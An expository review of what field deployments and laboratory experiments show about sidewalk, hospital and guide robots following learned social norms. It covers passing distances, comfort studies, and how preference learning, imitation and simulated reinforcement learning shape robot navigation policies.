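# What field deployments of sidewalk, hospital and guide robots show about learned social norms

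## Sidewalk, hospital and guide robots, and what a social norm is

When a knee-high delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a sidewalk too narrow for both to keep going straight, one of them has to slow down, stop or step aside. Two people usually settle this in about a second, with a glance and a small turn of the shoulders. A robot needs software to decide what to do, and engineers call this problem social robot navigation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, and perhaps improves.

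Part of the answer can come from laboratory trials in which volunteers judge how close a robot may pass, and from recordings of pedestrians walking around one another. A learned norm is a regularity in a robot's behavior that comes from such data rather than from a rule an engineer wrote. Researchers need field deployments to find out whether learned norms hold up outside the laboratory. In a field deployment, robots do their ordinary jobs among people who were not recruited for a study. Most of those people are bystanders, who meet the robot without having chosen to use it. MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, told a conference that more people will walk next to one of its robots than will ever get a delivery from one (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*).

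### Three families of robot

Starship Technologies, founded in 2014 by Skype's chief architect and one of Skype's co-founders, says it runs the world's largest autonomous delivery network. The company's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, making over 125,000 road crossings a day. The Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* lists the robot in its collection as 57 centimetres high without its flag, 57 wide and 70 long. According to the company's public FAQ, *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?*, the robots have a top speed of about 6.4 kilometres an hour, roughly a brisk walk, and sense their surroundings with twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light.

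Serve's third-generation robot is faster. It can reach 18 kilometres an hour, a good runner's pace, and carries cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, puts the fleet at over 2,000 sidewalk robots at the end of 2025. But for April to June 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of only 792 robots, including its hospital robots, made deliveries on a given day, and each was available for about twelve hours.

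In June 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its work on US university campuses, which its chief executive described as "closed, controlled environments", and move over 1,200 robots, about two fifths of the fleet it had reported in April, to grocery delivery in European and American cities. Whatever the software learned from students on campus paths will now have to work around shoppers, commuters and people with strollers. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use.

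Hospital transport robots work largely among staff who see the same machines every shift. The TUG, made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon, looks like a filing cabinet on wheels and carries food, linen, medicines and blood samples at a few miles an hour. Becker's Hospital Review's *Big hearts of steel* described 25 of them at a San Francisco hospital that opened in 2014, covering about 500 miles a day over 1,300 trips, mostly through back corridors. Aethon estimated in 2014 that its robots made 50,000 deliveries a week, but that figure is too old to describe the present fleet. Serve acquired a newer robot, Moxi, when it bought Diligent Robotics in January 2026. Moxi rides elevators, opens secured doors with a badge reader and enters patient care areas, so it meets patients and visitors as well as nurses. Serve added two hospitals in the first half of 2026 and extended seven contracts.

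Guide robots lead people to a gate, a counter or an exhibit. Incheon International Airport near Seoul put a group of them, called Airstar, into service in 2018, and museums have tried them since the 1990s. They are usually taller than delivery robots, with a screen that a standing person can read, and they must match the pace of whoever is following. A guide is also meant to have people near it, whereas a delivery robot mostly needs to get past them. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep a greater distance from people than a guide does, so it is doubtful that one passing distance could suit every family of robots.

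### Learned, hand-written and remote control

A robot's policy is the function that turns what it senses into its next movement. In commercial robots, engineers usually train some parts of the policy on data, write others by hand, and leave difficult cases to a remote operator connected over a mobile network.

Serve says its trained models recognise sidewalk surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where moving things will go next. How the robot uses these predictions is less clear. In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, describes a combination of "end-to-end learning" and rule-based constraints. The robot continually estimates risk and adjusts its speed, moving quickly in open areas and slowly near blind corners, while a hand-written guardrail based on physics keeps it within fixed limits. Streeter mentions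 "proximity rules" but gives no distances.

Streeter gives a braking rate of roughly half the acceleration of gravity, which Serve chose to match the way pedestrians and cyclists slow down. At that rate, a robot needs about two and a half metres to stop from its top speed and about twenty centimetres from an ordinary walking pace, before any allowance for reaction time. A rule that made the robot stay at least its stopping distance from people would keep a fast robot well clear of them. An observer might see this as courtesy, even though the rule would use no data about what people find courteous.

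At Starship the balance between learning and hand-written code is harder to determine. In *Insight*, Pärnamaa (2018), then a deep learning engineer at the company, described a fleet built from trainable units, mostly neural networks. The chief executive, Ahti Heinla, later described a mixture of hand-written C++ code, neural networks and remote human help, according to TBPN Digest's *Starship's Ahti Heinla* (2025), an interview summary. He said this was because a fully learned system would be hard to prove safe at 100,000 road crossings a day. The company says publicly that its robot slows down when an object is beside it and stops when an object is in front. A trained model could produce this behavior, although the description sounds like a hand-written rule.

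Remote operators complicate things further because they sometimes control the robots. Serve's supervisors watch the fleet by video and help at some intersections or when a robot cannot get through. One supervisor can look after several robots, and a robot's emergency brake overrides a supervisor who steers it towards a collision. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* calls Serve's rate of remote assistance "the hidden labor line". Starship Technologies claims over 99 percent autonomy in *7 million deliveries and counting*, with nobody controlling the robots remotely and human assistants on standby. It says elsewhere that remote operators can take control when a robot needs help. The two statements are compatible if control is rare, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts minutes, metres or deliveries. If it counted road crossings,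 the remaining one percent could still be 1,250 crossings a day.

If the robot on the narrow sidewalk stops a metre short of the pedestrian, a trained model may have forecast that their paths would cross, a hand-written proximity rule may have triggered, or a remote supervisor may have paused the robot. The stop looks the same on film in every case, so outside researchers can't tell the cause from video alone. The companies have commercial reasons to keep that information private. Serve's annual report describes confidentiality agreements with employees, consultants, vendors and customers, and limits on who may see its proprietary information. Its 62 patents and applications disclose some methods, but they don't show which software a particular robot was running at a particular time.

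The software also changes. Serve Robotics updates its models frequently and has bought Vayu Robotics, which develops foundation models (large general-purpose models) for machines that move in the physical world. Scott (2026) reported in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ: SERV) Bets NVIDIA DRIVE Deal...* that by December 2026 Serve was evaluating another model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, for sidewalk navigation. Two studies of the same make of robot, a year apart, may therefore have tested different policies. A field study of a commercial robot can show that its behavior causes problems among people, but usually cannot show that a learned norm was to blame.

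Two of Burk Chun's stories show the difficulty. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot froze in front of a pet baby goat, an animal its training data had not prepared it for, so the fault was fairly clearly in a learned part of the system. When the company expanded to Miami Beach, the cautious routing that suited fast Los Angeles intersections was a poor fit for drivers who cruise. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether engineers had set that caution by hand or the software had learned it from Los Angeles data. Only in the second case would it be a learned norm that did not transfer to a new city.

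### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more strictly than the everyday use of "norm" for anything usual. On her account, a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a group when enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule in situations of that kind. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish those who don't. If members lose either belief, they no longer prefer to comply. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone obeys it, because people who know the rule and would otherwise follow it have come to think that nobody else does.

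A pedestrian who steps off the kerb for someone pushing a stroller is probably following a norm in this sense. She expects others to do the same and expects a sour look if she stays put. If she keeps to the right only because she always has, and would do so even in a town where everyone kept left, that is a habit. If she would switch sides to avoid bumping into people, it is a convention, which requires only the empirical expectation and not anyone's approval. Francis and colleagues count following such conventions as complying with social norms, which is reasonable for engineering but looser than Bicchieri's usage.

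A law also differs from a social norm because it applies whether or not anyone expects others to obey it. According to Serve, more than 25 US states have legal frameworks permitting sidewalk delivery robots. A statute can specify who must yield, but pedestrians and robots may still behave differently.

Comfort is what researchers most easily confuse with a norm, because they can measure it. Francis and colleagues keep the two apart, treating comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. They also use a distance of 1.2 metres, which is the outer edge of "personal" distance in proxemics, the study of the space people keep around themselves. Suppose laboratory volunteers say, on average, that they want a robot to leave them that much room. The robot is 57 centimetres wide and a pedestrian takes up perhaps 50, so the sidewalk would have to be nearly 2.3 metres wide. On a 1.5-metre sidewalk,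 with the robot and the pedestrian at opposite edges, the gap is about 43 centimetres. Two strangers can pass each other at that distance without breaking a norm.

Each volunteer said what they would like the robot to do, but not whether they think other people keep such a distance or would disapprove of someone who came closer. To find a norm, an experimenter would have to ask about those beliefs too, then change them and see whether behaviour changed. If a volunteer wants 1.2 metres whatever anyone else does or thinks, the preference is unconditional, and it remains a preference rather than a norm even if everyone in the city shares it.

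It is also unclear whom a norm about robots would bind. A robot has no expectations of others in Bicchieri's sense, so at most it can conform to a rule that people hold, and they may not hold one yet. "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," Burk Chun told the conference, but that is one company's view, and pedestrians may not share it. People accommodate robots by stepping aside, waiting for them or freeing them from snowbanks, but they may do so out of politeness, caution or curiosity. The robot's errand can also matter. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than being polite. Most people would presumably step aside for that robot and think others should too, but they have less reason to do so for a robot delivering lunch.

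### What each kind of evidence can show

A laboratory trial can isolate the effect of one factor, such as passing distance, by keeping the corridor and the robot the same. However, the volunteers know they are in a study, and a delay caused by the robot doesn't make them late for work. Simulation allows thousands of encounters under identical conditions, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the simulated pedestrians do only what their programmers thought of. If none of them stops to film the robot, the simulation doesn't test how the policy handles people who do.

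Camera counts from real streets can establish how often robots and people meet, how close they come and which of them moves, but they give little evidence of why. In fieldwork, a researcher follows robots around and talks to the people who meet them. This gives better evidence of people's reasons, and so of the expectations that make something a norm, but it usually covers a few sites and cannot produce reliable rates. In a field experiment, researchers put their own robot among passers-by and vary its behavior. Because they know the robot's policy, or steer it themselves while hidden (a Wizard-of-Oz study), they can connect people's reactions to a known rule outside the laboratory. However, the robot often has no real job to do.

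Published field research probably makes public robot deployments look smoother than they are. Drawing on 42 years of combined experience, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that academic publishing gives researchers little incentive to submit negative results, so groups repeat one another's mistakes. One of their examples is the halting problem, in which a robot stops so abruptly that it startles passers-by into dodging it. Experienced teams expect this, but much of what they know stays within the team.

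Incident reports have the opposite bias, because people file them when something has gone wrong. A single report can prove that a robot hit someone or blocked a wheelchair, but calculating an incident rate also requires the number of encounters that passed without trouble. Starship's figure of 125,000 crossings a day covers road crossings and doesn't include how many people its robots met.

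## Laboratory experiments on passing a robot

The simplest way to find out how close a robot may come to people is to send one past them and ask. In a corridor pass, a volunteer and a robot usually start at opposite ends of a hallway, and the volunteer rates the encounter afterwards. In an approach trial, the volunteer stays put and the robot comes to them. *CALM* (2026), for example, sent a 1.18-metre humanoid straight at a seated person from 3.5 metres away, with its arms in one of four positions. Approach trials mostly concern robots that are about to start a conversation, so corridor passes are closer to what a delivery or hospital robot does.

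Volunteers fill in questionnaires, rating their agreement with statements such as "the robot's movement was smooth" on a five- or seven-point scale. Many laboratories also track motion, using sensors on the robot or cameras that follow markers on the volunteer's helmet or headband. Tracking shows how close the person and the robot actually came and which of them moved aside, and it sometimes reveals effects that people don't report.

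### Distance, direction and speed

Most of this research starts from distances that the anthropologist Edward Hall set out in the 1960s, when he founded proxemics. He put the outer limit of intimate distance at about 45 centimetres, personal distance at 1.2 metres and social distance at about 3.5 metres, with public distance beyond that. He was describing people interacting with one another, not walking past. *User Localization During Human-Robot Interaction* notes that he warned that his figures came from a particular sample of adults and did not generalise.

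Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, measured how comfort grows with distance when both parties are moving. Thirty-two people walked along a taped line while Pepper, a humanoid robot, drove past at 0.35 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace. The distance between their centres ranged from 50 to 130 centimetres. On a seven-point scale, average comfort rose from 4.1 at 50 centimetres to 6.7 at 110, and beyond 90 centimetres each further step made no reliable difference. The researchers fitted this curve:

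comfort = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here d is the distance in centimetres and σ sets how far the discomfort extends. A rating of 6 corresponds to about 80 centimetres, which leaves 36 centimetres between the robot's edge and the person's. By this standard, the 43-centimetre gap between a delivery robot and a pedestrian on a 1.5-metre sidewalk would be fairly comfortable, at least if the robot moved as slowly as Pepper.

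But the curve shifted with the order of the trials. When the robot came closer on each pass, σ was about 44 centimetres; when it moved farther away each time, σ was about 34. Volunteers therefore gave a rating of 6 at roughly 90 centimetres in the first case and 70 in the second. They were probably comparing each pass with the one before, so the experiment does not give a single comfortable distance.

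In a second experiment, with usable data from 21 volunteers and an industrial robot, comfort generally fell as the robot's speed rose towards 1.7 metres a second. Comfort averaged 5.5 when the robot came towards the volunteers and 4.6 when it overtook them. Neggers and colleagues think overtaking was less comfortable because people can't see what a robot behind them is about to do. That is plausible, but at 1.25 metres a second the robot often failed to get past and trailed just behind the volunteer, which many people would dislike in itself. Volunteers also edged away from the robot, by about 12 centimetres on average at the closest setting, so the actual distances were somewhat larger than the researchers had set.

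The effect of speed also appears outside the laboratory. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* analyses crowd recordings in which the closest distance between people and a robot grew by about 40 centimetres for each extra metre per second. The increase was half as large in dense crowds, where people had less room to move away.

### Who goes first

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) asked whether people avoid a robot as they avoid another person. Seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium and through a gate between high walls. Beyond the gate, a robot crossed their path in a straight line at 1.4 metres a second. The researchers timed the robot's start so that it and the walker were on course to collide, narrowly miss or pass clear of each other. They used the tracking data to calculate,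 at each moment, how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction, and which would reach the crossing point first.

In some ways the volunteers treated the robot like a person. They made little or no adjustment when the predicted gap was more than about a metre, and otherwise finished adjusting well before they met it. But they were much more willing to let it go first than they would be with a person. In 174 of the 243 trials the walker was on course to pass ahead of the robot, but in 70 of those (40 percent) the walker gave way instead. No walker who was on course to pass behind the robot went ahead of it. In earlier research, observers could predict which of two pedestrians would go first with 95 percent confidence while the pair were still 2.5 metres from the point where their paths crossed, before either had adjusted.

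Vassallo and colleagues suggest that the volunteers accommodated the robot because they didn't know what it would do, had little experience of such machines and feared for their legs. But the volunteers may also have learned, over about forty trials each, that the robot never yielded, and the instructions had described it as an obstacle. Two pedestrians both adjust to avoid each other, so a fairer comparison would have been with a person who walked straight on regardless. The experiment shows that people accommodated a robot that didn't give way, but not whether they did so because it was a robot.

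### What predicted comfort

*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) tested speeds closer to those of delivery robots. Thirty-two volunteers each made five passes in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. For half of them the robot moved at a constant 1.4 metres a second, and for the other half at 2.8. Starship's top speed, about 1.8 metres a second, is between the two, while Serve's, at 5, is well above both. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, an operator steered the robot by remote control.

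Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher. The best single predictor of comfort was projected time-to-collision, the distance between robot and person divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. If a person walking at 1.4 metres a second is 2.8 metres from a robot approaching at the same speed, the projected time is one second. If the robot's speed is 2.8 metres a second instead, the time is two thirds of a second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the correlation with comfort was 0.27 for the lowest projected time in each pass, 0.22 for the closest distance and 0.21 for speed. Neither the sideways gap as the robot drew level nor the sharpness of its turn was reliably related to comfort.

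These relationships are weak, and combining the measurements helps less than the reported odds ratio suggests. Jafari and colleagues built a score from six measurements and report that the odds of a pedestrian being comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the score predicted comfort as when it didn't. The score classified 96 of 145 passes correctly, but the volunteers were comfortable in 95 of those passes, so always predicting comfort would have done almost as well. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested the score on the same passes they had used to build it.

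People differed considerably in how they rated similar passes. The researchers had expected ratings to vary less at higher speeds, but the standard deviation was 1.12 points at 2.8 metres a second and 0.94 at 1.4. Over five passes, the slow group's average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.81, while the fast group's rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Neither trend was statistically significant with sixteen people in each group, but if both are real, the effect of speed had disappeared by the fifth pass.

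The same team's *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), apparently with the same 32 volunteers, compares the steered passes with passes in which the robot drove itself. The robot followed one of two social force models, hand-written formulas that treat people and walls as if they pushed the robot away. Volunteers found the operator's driving at 1.4 metres a second smoother and more comfortable than the better of the two formulas, although the formula kept about the same distance and left more time before a possible collision. The distance and time measurements therefore did not capture something people liked about the human steering. In pilot runs the operators had also kept slowing down unprompted, which may have been a courtesy, but the researchers removed this behaviour by fixing the speed to make the comparison fair.

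Slowing down can also make people uncomfortable. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026) tested four social force models in 200 passes with ten men. The two models based on time-to-collision made the robot slow early and nearly stop just before it reached the pedestrian. This was safer by the physical measures, but some of the men took it for hesitation and reported more discomfort. The researchers had told the men to react to the robot as if it were a bicycle on a sidewalk. This instruction encouraged both sides to give way, but it also gave the men a rule to apply, whereas people on a street have to decide for themselves whether to treat a delivery robot like a bicycle.

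### Moving aside early

Engineers at Woven by Toyota wanted a delivery robot for apartment buildings to make its intentions clear sooner. In a pilot for *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), ten people met a robot under hidden human control in a straight corridor. The robot either kept to one side throughout, stopped 6, 8 or 10 metres away, or started in the middle and moved aside at one of those distances. People generally liked stopping least, and some worried that a robot already at the side might suddenly change position. They preferred it to move aside, but six metres felt uncomfortably close and some found ten confusing, so the team chose eight.

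The engineers then programmed this choice into the robot and tested it on 42 company employees. In head-on encounters, the employees rated it safer and smoother than driving at a constant speed, slowing down or stopping, though not reliably more polite than stopping. The employees didn't get down the corridor any faster. At blind corners they had no clear preference. Some wanted a sign that the robot had noticed them, while others wanted it to do nothing special.

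In the head-on encounters, the robot drove 20 centimetres closer to the wall when it moved aside than in the other conditions, so the employees may have favoured this behaviour for the extra room as well as the early warning. The eight-metre figure is also specific to a robot travelling at 0.4 metres a second. At that speed, the distance gives an ordinary walker about five seconds' notice. At Serve's top speed, it would give little more than one second.

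In one questionnaire item, Shiba and colleagues asked whether the robot's navigation was appropriate by the standards of "our social convention". This was the closest any question in these corridor studies came to addressing a social norm, and they averaged it with four other items into a score for smoothness.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) examined conventions through people's movements. Forty-five volunteers walked back and forth in a hallway two metres wide, placing stickers in a pretend factory inspection, while a robot came towards them at 0.33 metres a second. Robot and volunteer passed on the same side in 69 percent of encounters, probably because of a convention. The two versions of the robot's software that didn't signal a side mostly left the choice to the volunteer. They followed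 the convention most often, but volunteers rated them no more competent than a version that picked its side at random. The highest competence ratings went to versions that signalled a side early and adapted to the one the person seemed to be choosing. Across all five versions, the robot did only 9 to 23 percent of the avoiding, and the volunteers did the rest.

None of these robots followed a learned norm. A person or a hand-written rule steered each of them, even when a trained model detected the people, as in the Toyota robot. The ratings can become the source of a learned norm only if engineers later fit a reward model to them.

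### Differences between cultures

People tend to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India, according to *ACME* (2026), a collection of robot and pedestrian recordings from five countries. The Toyota robot moves to its left because that is the custom in Japan. In a German apartment block, the same rule would put it on the side oncoming residents expect to use.

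Preferred distances also vary widely, both between and within countries. *Proximity and gaze influences facial temperature* describes a study in which people from five nations placed a doll at the distance they would keep in conversation. Scots put it farthest away and Greeks nearest. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* cites a survey of 614 people in Croatia, who marked on a drawing how near a stranger could come before they felt uncomfortable. The average was 109 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 29, so a robot set to the average would suit many Croatians badly. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, about one person in six wanted more than 138 centimetres and another one in six was content with less than 80.

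Studies with dolls and drawings measure distances between imagined people standing still, and there is less evidence about robots. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), a position paper, cites several studies in which people preferred robots that followed the norms of their own culture. In a Japanese experiment on narrow corridors, *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022), a robot turned its body towards the person to make room. Some participants felt welcomed and others felt watched, although all of them were Japanese. The corridor studies from Taiwan, Japan, the Netherlands and Michigan used different robots at different speeds, so comparing their results can't show the effect of culture.

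### Who took part, and what the corridor left out

The volunteers were mostly young and well disposed towards robots. Of the 32 people in the Taiwanese hallway, 20 were already familiar with mobile robots. Before the trials, the group rated its trust in them at 3.84 out of 5, which the researchers consider higher than in neutral populations. The ten men came from a mechanical engineering department and gave a trust rating of 4.0. Goyal and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, and their volunteers were 22 on average. Shiba and colleagues used employees of the company developing the robot and excluded anyone with a traumatic experience involving a robot. The public would probably be less comfortable than these groups were. Comparisons between two speeds or two rules may be more reliable, unless wary people react more strongly to a fast robot, which would be hard to detect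 in these samples.

Hardly any of the volunteers had somewhere to be, so their ratings could hide how much people resent delay. *PopNavShift* (2026) cites evidence that time pressure changes how fast people cross and what gaps they accept, and a walker late for a train might not have let the gymnasium robot go first. Goyal and colleagues came closest to testing busy pedestrians when they had a second group of 45 complete a listening test on a phone while walking. Unlike the first group, these volunteers did not rate the robot's behaviours differently, although they still walked more smoothly beside the robot when it used the best one. Questionnaires may therefore miss real differences when people are distracted.

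Nearly all the controlled passes also involved one person at a time. An exception is *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018), in which eleven participants walked past a moving robot at normal and faster speeds. Experiments without groups can't show whether a robot that keeps a comfortable distance from each person would still drive between two friends who are talking. Similarly, a robot could stay a metre from everyone in a queue and still push in. A comfort rating based on distance wouldn't capture this, because the norm concerns whose turn it is.

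No corridor study reported testing children or people using wheelchairs, walking frames or white canes. Children may run towards a robot instead of away from it, so a policy based on adults' behaviour could wrongly predict that they will make room. When volunteers do more than three quarters of the avoiding, a good average rating may depend on their ability to sidestep, which is a concern for people with mobility aids. Someone in a wheelchair on a narrow sidewalk may have no room to move aside, and the average rating would not show this.

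Laboratory experiments also lack the repeated encounters that nurses have with a hospital robot. At most, participants pass the robot a few dozen times in a single session. Researchers can't tell from such short experiments whether a preference will last or is a novelty effect that fades as people get used to the robot, and they can't detect irritation that takes weeks to build up.

Unlike bystanders on a sidewalk, the volunteers had agreed to meet a robot, and several of the studies paid them for it. A bystander may think the robot shouldn't be there at all, and a scale from uncomfortable to comfortable doesn't measure that view. Someone who objects might refuse to move or deliberately block the robot's way. Shiba and colleagues report that one of the 42 Toyota employees in their study took a "clearly provocative stance toward the robot", and they removed that person from the analysis.

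## How preferences and recorded walking become a robot's behaviour

Engineers have three main ways to turn human judgements and human movement into a policy. They can fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of movements, learn from recordings of people walking, or let the robot practise in a simulated crowd, where a formula scores its behaviour. Many recent systems combine these methods. Each method involves an assumption about how people respond to a robot, and a wrong assumption can produce a bad policy even from good data.

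### Fitting a reward model to choices

People often find it easier to choose between two movements than to score one on a scale. In preference learning, engineers show volunteers pairs of passes, A and B, and record which one they prefer. They then look for a function R that gives every movement a single number, so that the numbers reproduce the choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

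P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two movements' rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts an even split. If A's reward is 1 point higher, it predicts that 73 percent will choose A, and if A's reward is 2 points higher, 88 percent. Once the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, a learning algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

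In an invented example, a robot in a wide corridor can pass a person in 12 seconds at a distance of 1.2 metres or in 10 seconds at 0.6 metres, and 80 percent of volunteers prefer the slower, wider pass. The formula gives 80 percent only if the wider pass scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, points more than the closer one. If the engineers deduct 0.5 points per second, the wider pass loses 1 point for its two extra seconds, so its extra 0.6 metres of clearance must add 2.39 points, or about 4 points per metre.

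The same robot now meets someone on a narrow sidewalk. It can wait 20 seconds for the person to come through, for a penalty of 10 points, or squeeze by at 0.4 metres. Squeezing by leaves 0.8 metres less clearance than the wide pass in the corridor, for a penalty of about 3.2 points, so the robot squeezes by. With these weights, it would never wait longer than 6.4 seconds to avoid passing that close.

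The reward model fits the volunteers' choices perfectly, but they never saw a pass at 0.4 metres and never compared squeezing by with waiting. The engineers drew a straight line through two other distances and extended it to 0.4 metres. Using a curve instead would not settle whether the robot should squeeze by or wait. If discomfort followed the curve that Neggers and colleagues fitted to their corridor ratings, the penalty for squeezing by would be about 6 to 12 points, depending on the order in which the volunteers in that study experienced the distances. The robot would wait only if the penalty were at the upper end of that range.

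The 80 percent figure also doesn't show who chose what. Every volunteer might lean towards the wider pass, or four in five might always want it while the fifth is in a hurry. The formula gives the same result in both cases. It also doesn't account for whose time is lost. In the corridor the volunteers were partly judging their own delay, whereas on the sidewalk the 20-second delay falls on the robot and its operator. A pedestrian who thinks robots should wait for people would reject any trade-off between the robot's time and her own interests, and a model that adds up costs can't represent her view unless engineers add a separate rule.

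Human choices are also expensive to collect. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with software that labels pairs of short simulator clips according to three written criteria. The label takes the place of the percentage a survey would have supplied. If the robot hits a pedestrian in only one clip, the other clip wins with a label of 0.9. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets closer to its goal wins with a label of about 0.7. Time spent dangerously close to a pedestrian shifts that label by less than 0.08, so it can weaken the preference for the faster clip but never reverse it. In the invented corridor, these criteria would favour the ten-second pass that 80 percent of people rejected.

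Chen and colleagues present the criteria as a way to quantify "broad social norms" without the subjectivity of human annotators. But the reward model learns only from those criteria, so the robot's behaviour is a smoothed version of a hand-written rule, not a learned norm, even though a neural network produces it.

In 500 simulated tests, policies trained on these labels reached the goal in 91 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the learning algorithm. Policies trained on choices labelled by humans reached it in 62 to 93 percent. But the tests favoured the written criteria because they measured collisions and progress towards the goal, which the criteria reward. The human annotators may have chosen on grounds that the tests didn't measure. The team also describes a run past five pedestrians by a physical robot, a small research machine called a TurtleBot 4, but gives no success rate and didn't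 ask the pedestrians what they thought.

### Learning from recorded walkers

Recordings of people walking are far more plentiful than recorded choices. The simplest way to use them is imitation learning, in which engineers train a policy to copy the movement the recorded person made in each situation. Small errors accumulate because a robot that drifts 20 centimetres from the recorded path is in a situation the walker never faced, so it is likely to make a larger error and drift further.

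Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, compared imitating human walkers with practising in simulation. They collected 44 first-person videos of walks through 29 cities and used computer vision to recover a map of the walkable ground and the tracks of the people in view. A policy that imitated the person holding the camera reached its goal in 55.3 percent of 2,155 test episodes from unfamiliar videos. Another policy, which practised in a simulator built from the same kind of video, where it could leave the recorded path, fail and try again, reached the goal in 91.4 percent. Imitating first and practising afterwards gave 90.0 percent, so starting with imitation did not improve the success rate.

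Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer what the recorded walkers were trying to achieve. In a common version, the probability that someone takes a path is proportional to exp R(path), which extends the formula for pairs to every path the person could have taken. Engineers look for the R that makes the recorded paths likely, and the robot then uses it to plan in places the recordings don't cover. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) lists several such systems. One plans routes that disturb people's expected paths as little as possible, and another represents which side people pass each other on and how they adjust their speed.

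The recovered reward can be hard to interpret. Suppose recorded pedestrians often pass each other with a gap of 43 centimetres on a narrow sidewalk. They may not mind that distance, or they may dislike it but have no room for more. Each may also have turned a shoulder to make it tolerable, which a robot on wheels can't do. A habit, a convention and a norm can also all produce the same recorded paths.

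*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added human judgements about where people may walk. The team, from Alibaba's mapping business Amap and Zhejiang University, trained its system on about 7 million samples, including 2 million paths reconstructed from internet videos, 1.7 million from simulation and 340,000 from real robots. Annotators also outlined the ground in 1.2 million images where both law and custom allow pedestrians to walk, including sidewalks and marked crossings but not bike lanes or ornamental lawns. In a final stage of training, the policy scored higher for staying well clear of forbidden ground.

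Of all the data behind these systems, the outlines come closest to recording a norm, because the annotators judged what is permissible rather than what they would enjoy. But the outlines only show where pedestrians may go. They don't cover where robots may go or who should give way to whom.

Guo and colleagues then ran a four-legged robot 20 times in each of three places. It succeeded 18 times at a street crossing, 16 times in an office park and 17 times in a shopping mall. Its total was 51 successes in 60 trials, compared with 37 for the best of the four rival systems. These trials are closer to a field deployment than most, but the robot had no job to do, and success was measured by completed runs without accounting for the reactions of passers-by.

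### Practising in simulated crowds

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries movements, receives a score after each one and gradually shifts towards those that lead to higher total scores. Early attempts cause many collisions, so engineers run this stage in simulation. Engineers also write the scoring formula, which often includes a penalty for getting close to people.

*NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly typical scoring formula. The robot gains 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 20 for a collision. If the nearest person or obstacle is d metres away, and d is less than 0.9, the main score for that moment is 0.5 × (d − 0.9), so the robot loses a quarter of a point at 0.4 metres. When everything is at least 0.9 metres away, the robot earns 3.2 points for each metre of progress. A smaller penalty discourages sharp turns.

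This formula does not distinguish between people and walls. On a 1.5-metre sidewalk with a wall on each side, a robot as wide as Starship's would be inside the penalty zone the whole way, even with nobody there, and would get no reward for moving forward until it arrived. Xia and colleagues tried their trained policy on a physical robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. They describe how it steered around people, but two demonstrations are too few to show how often it would fail.

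Penalising a robot for getting close to people doesn't always keep it at a distance. Wang and colleagues added such a penalty to their simulator, subtracting up to 0.1 points for each tenth of a second the robot spent within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian. The robot's success rate fell from 91.4 to 85.0 percent, and its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4 to 11.5 percent. It also spent more time within 1.2 metres of pedestrians, 0.42 seconds per episode instead of 0.19. The team doesn't explain these results and reports only one version of the penalty, so a different version might have worked.

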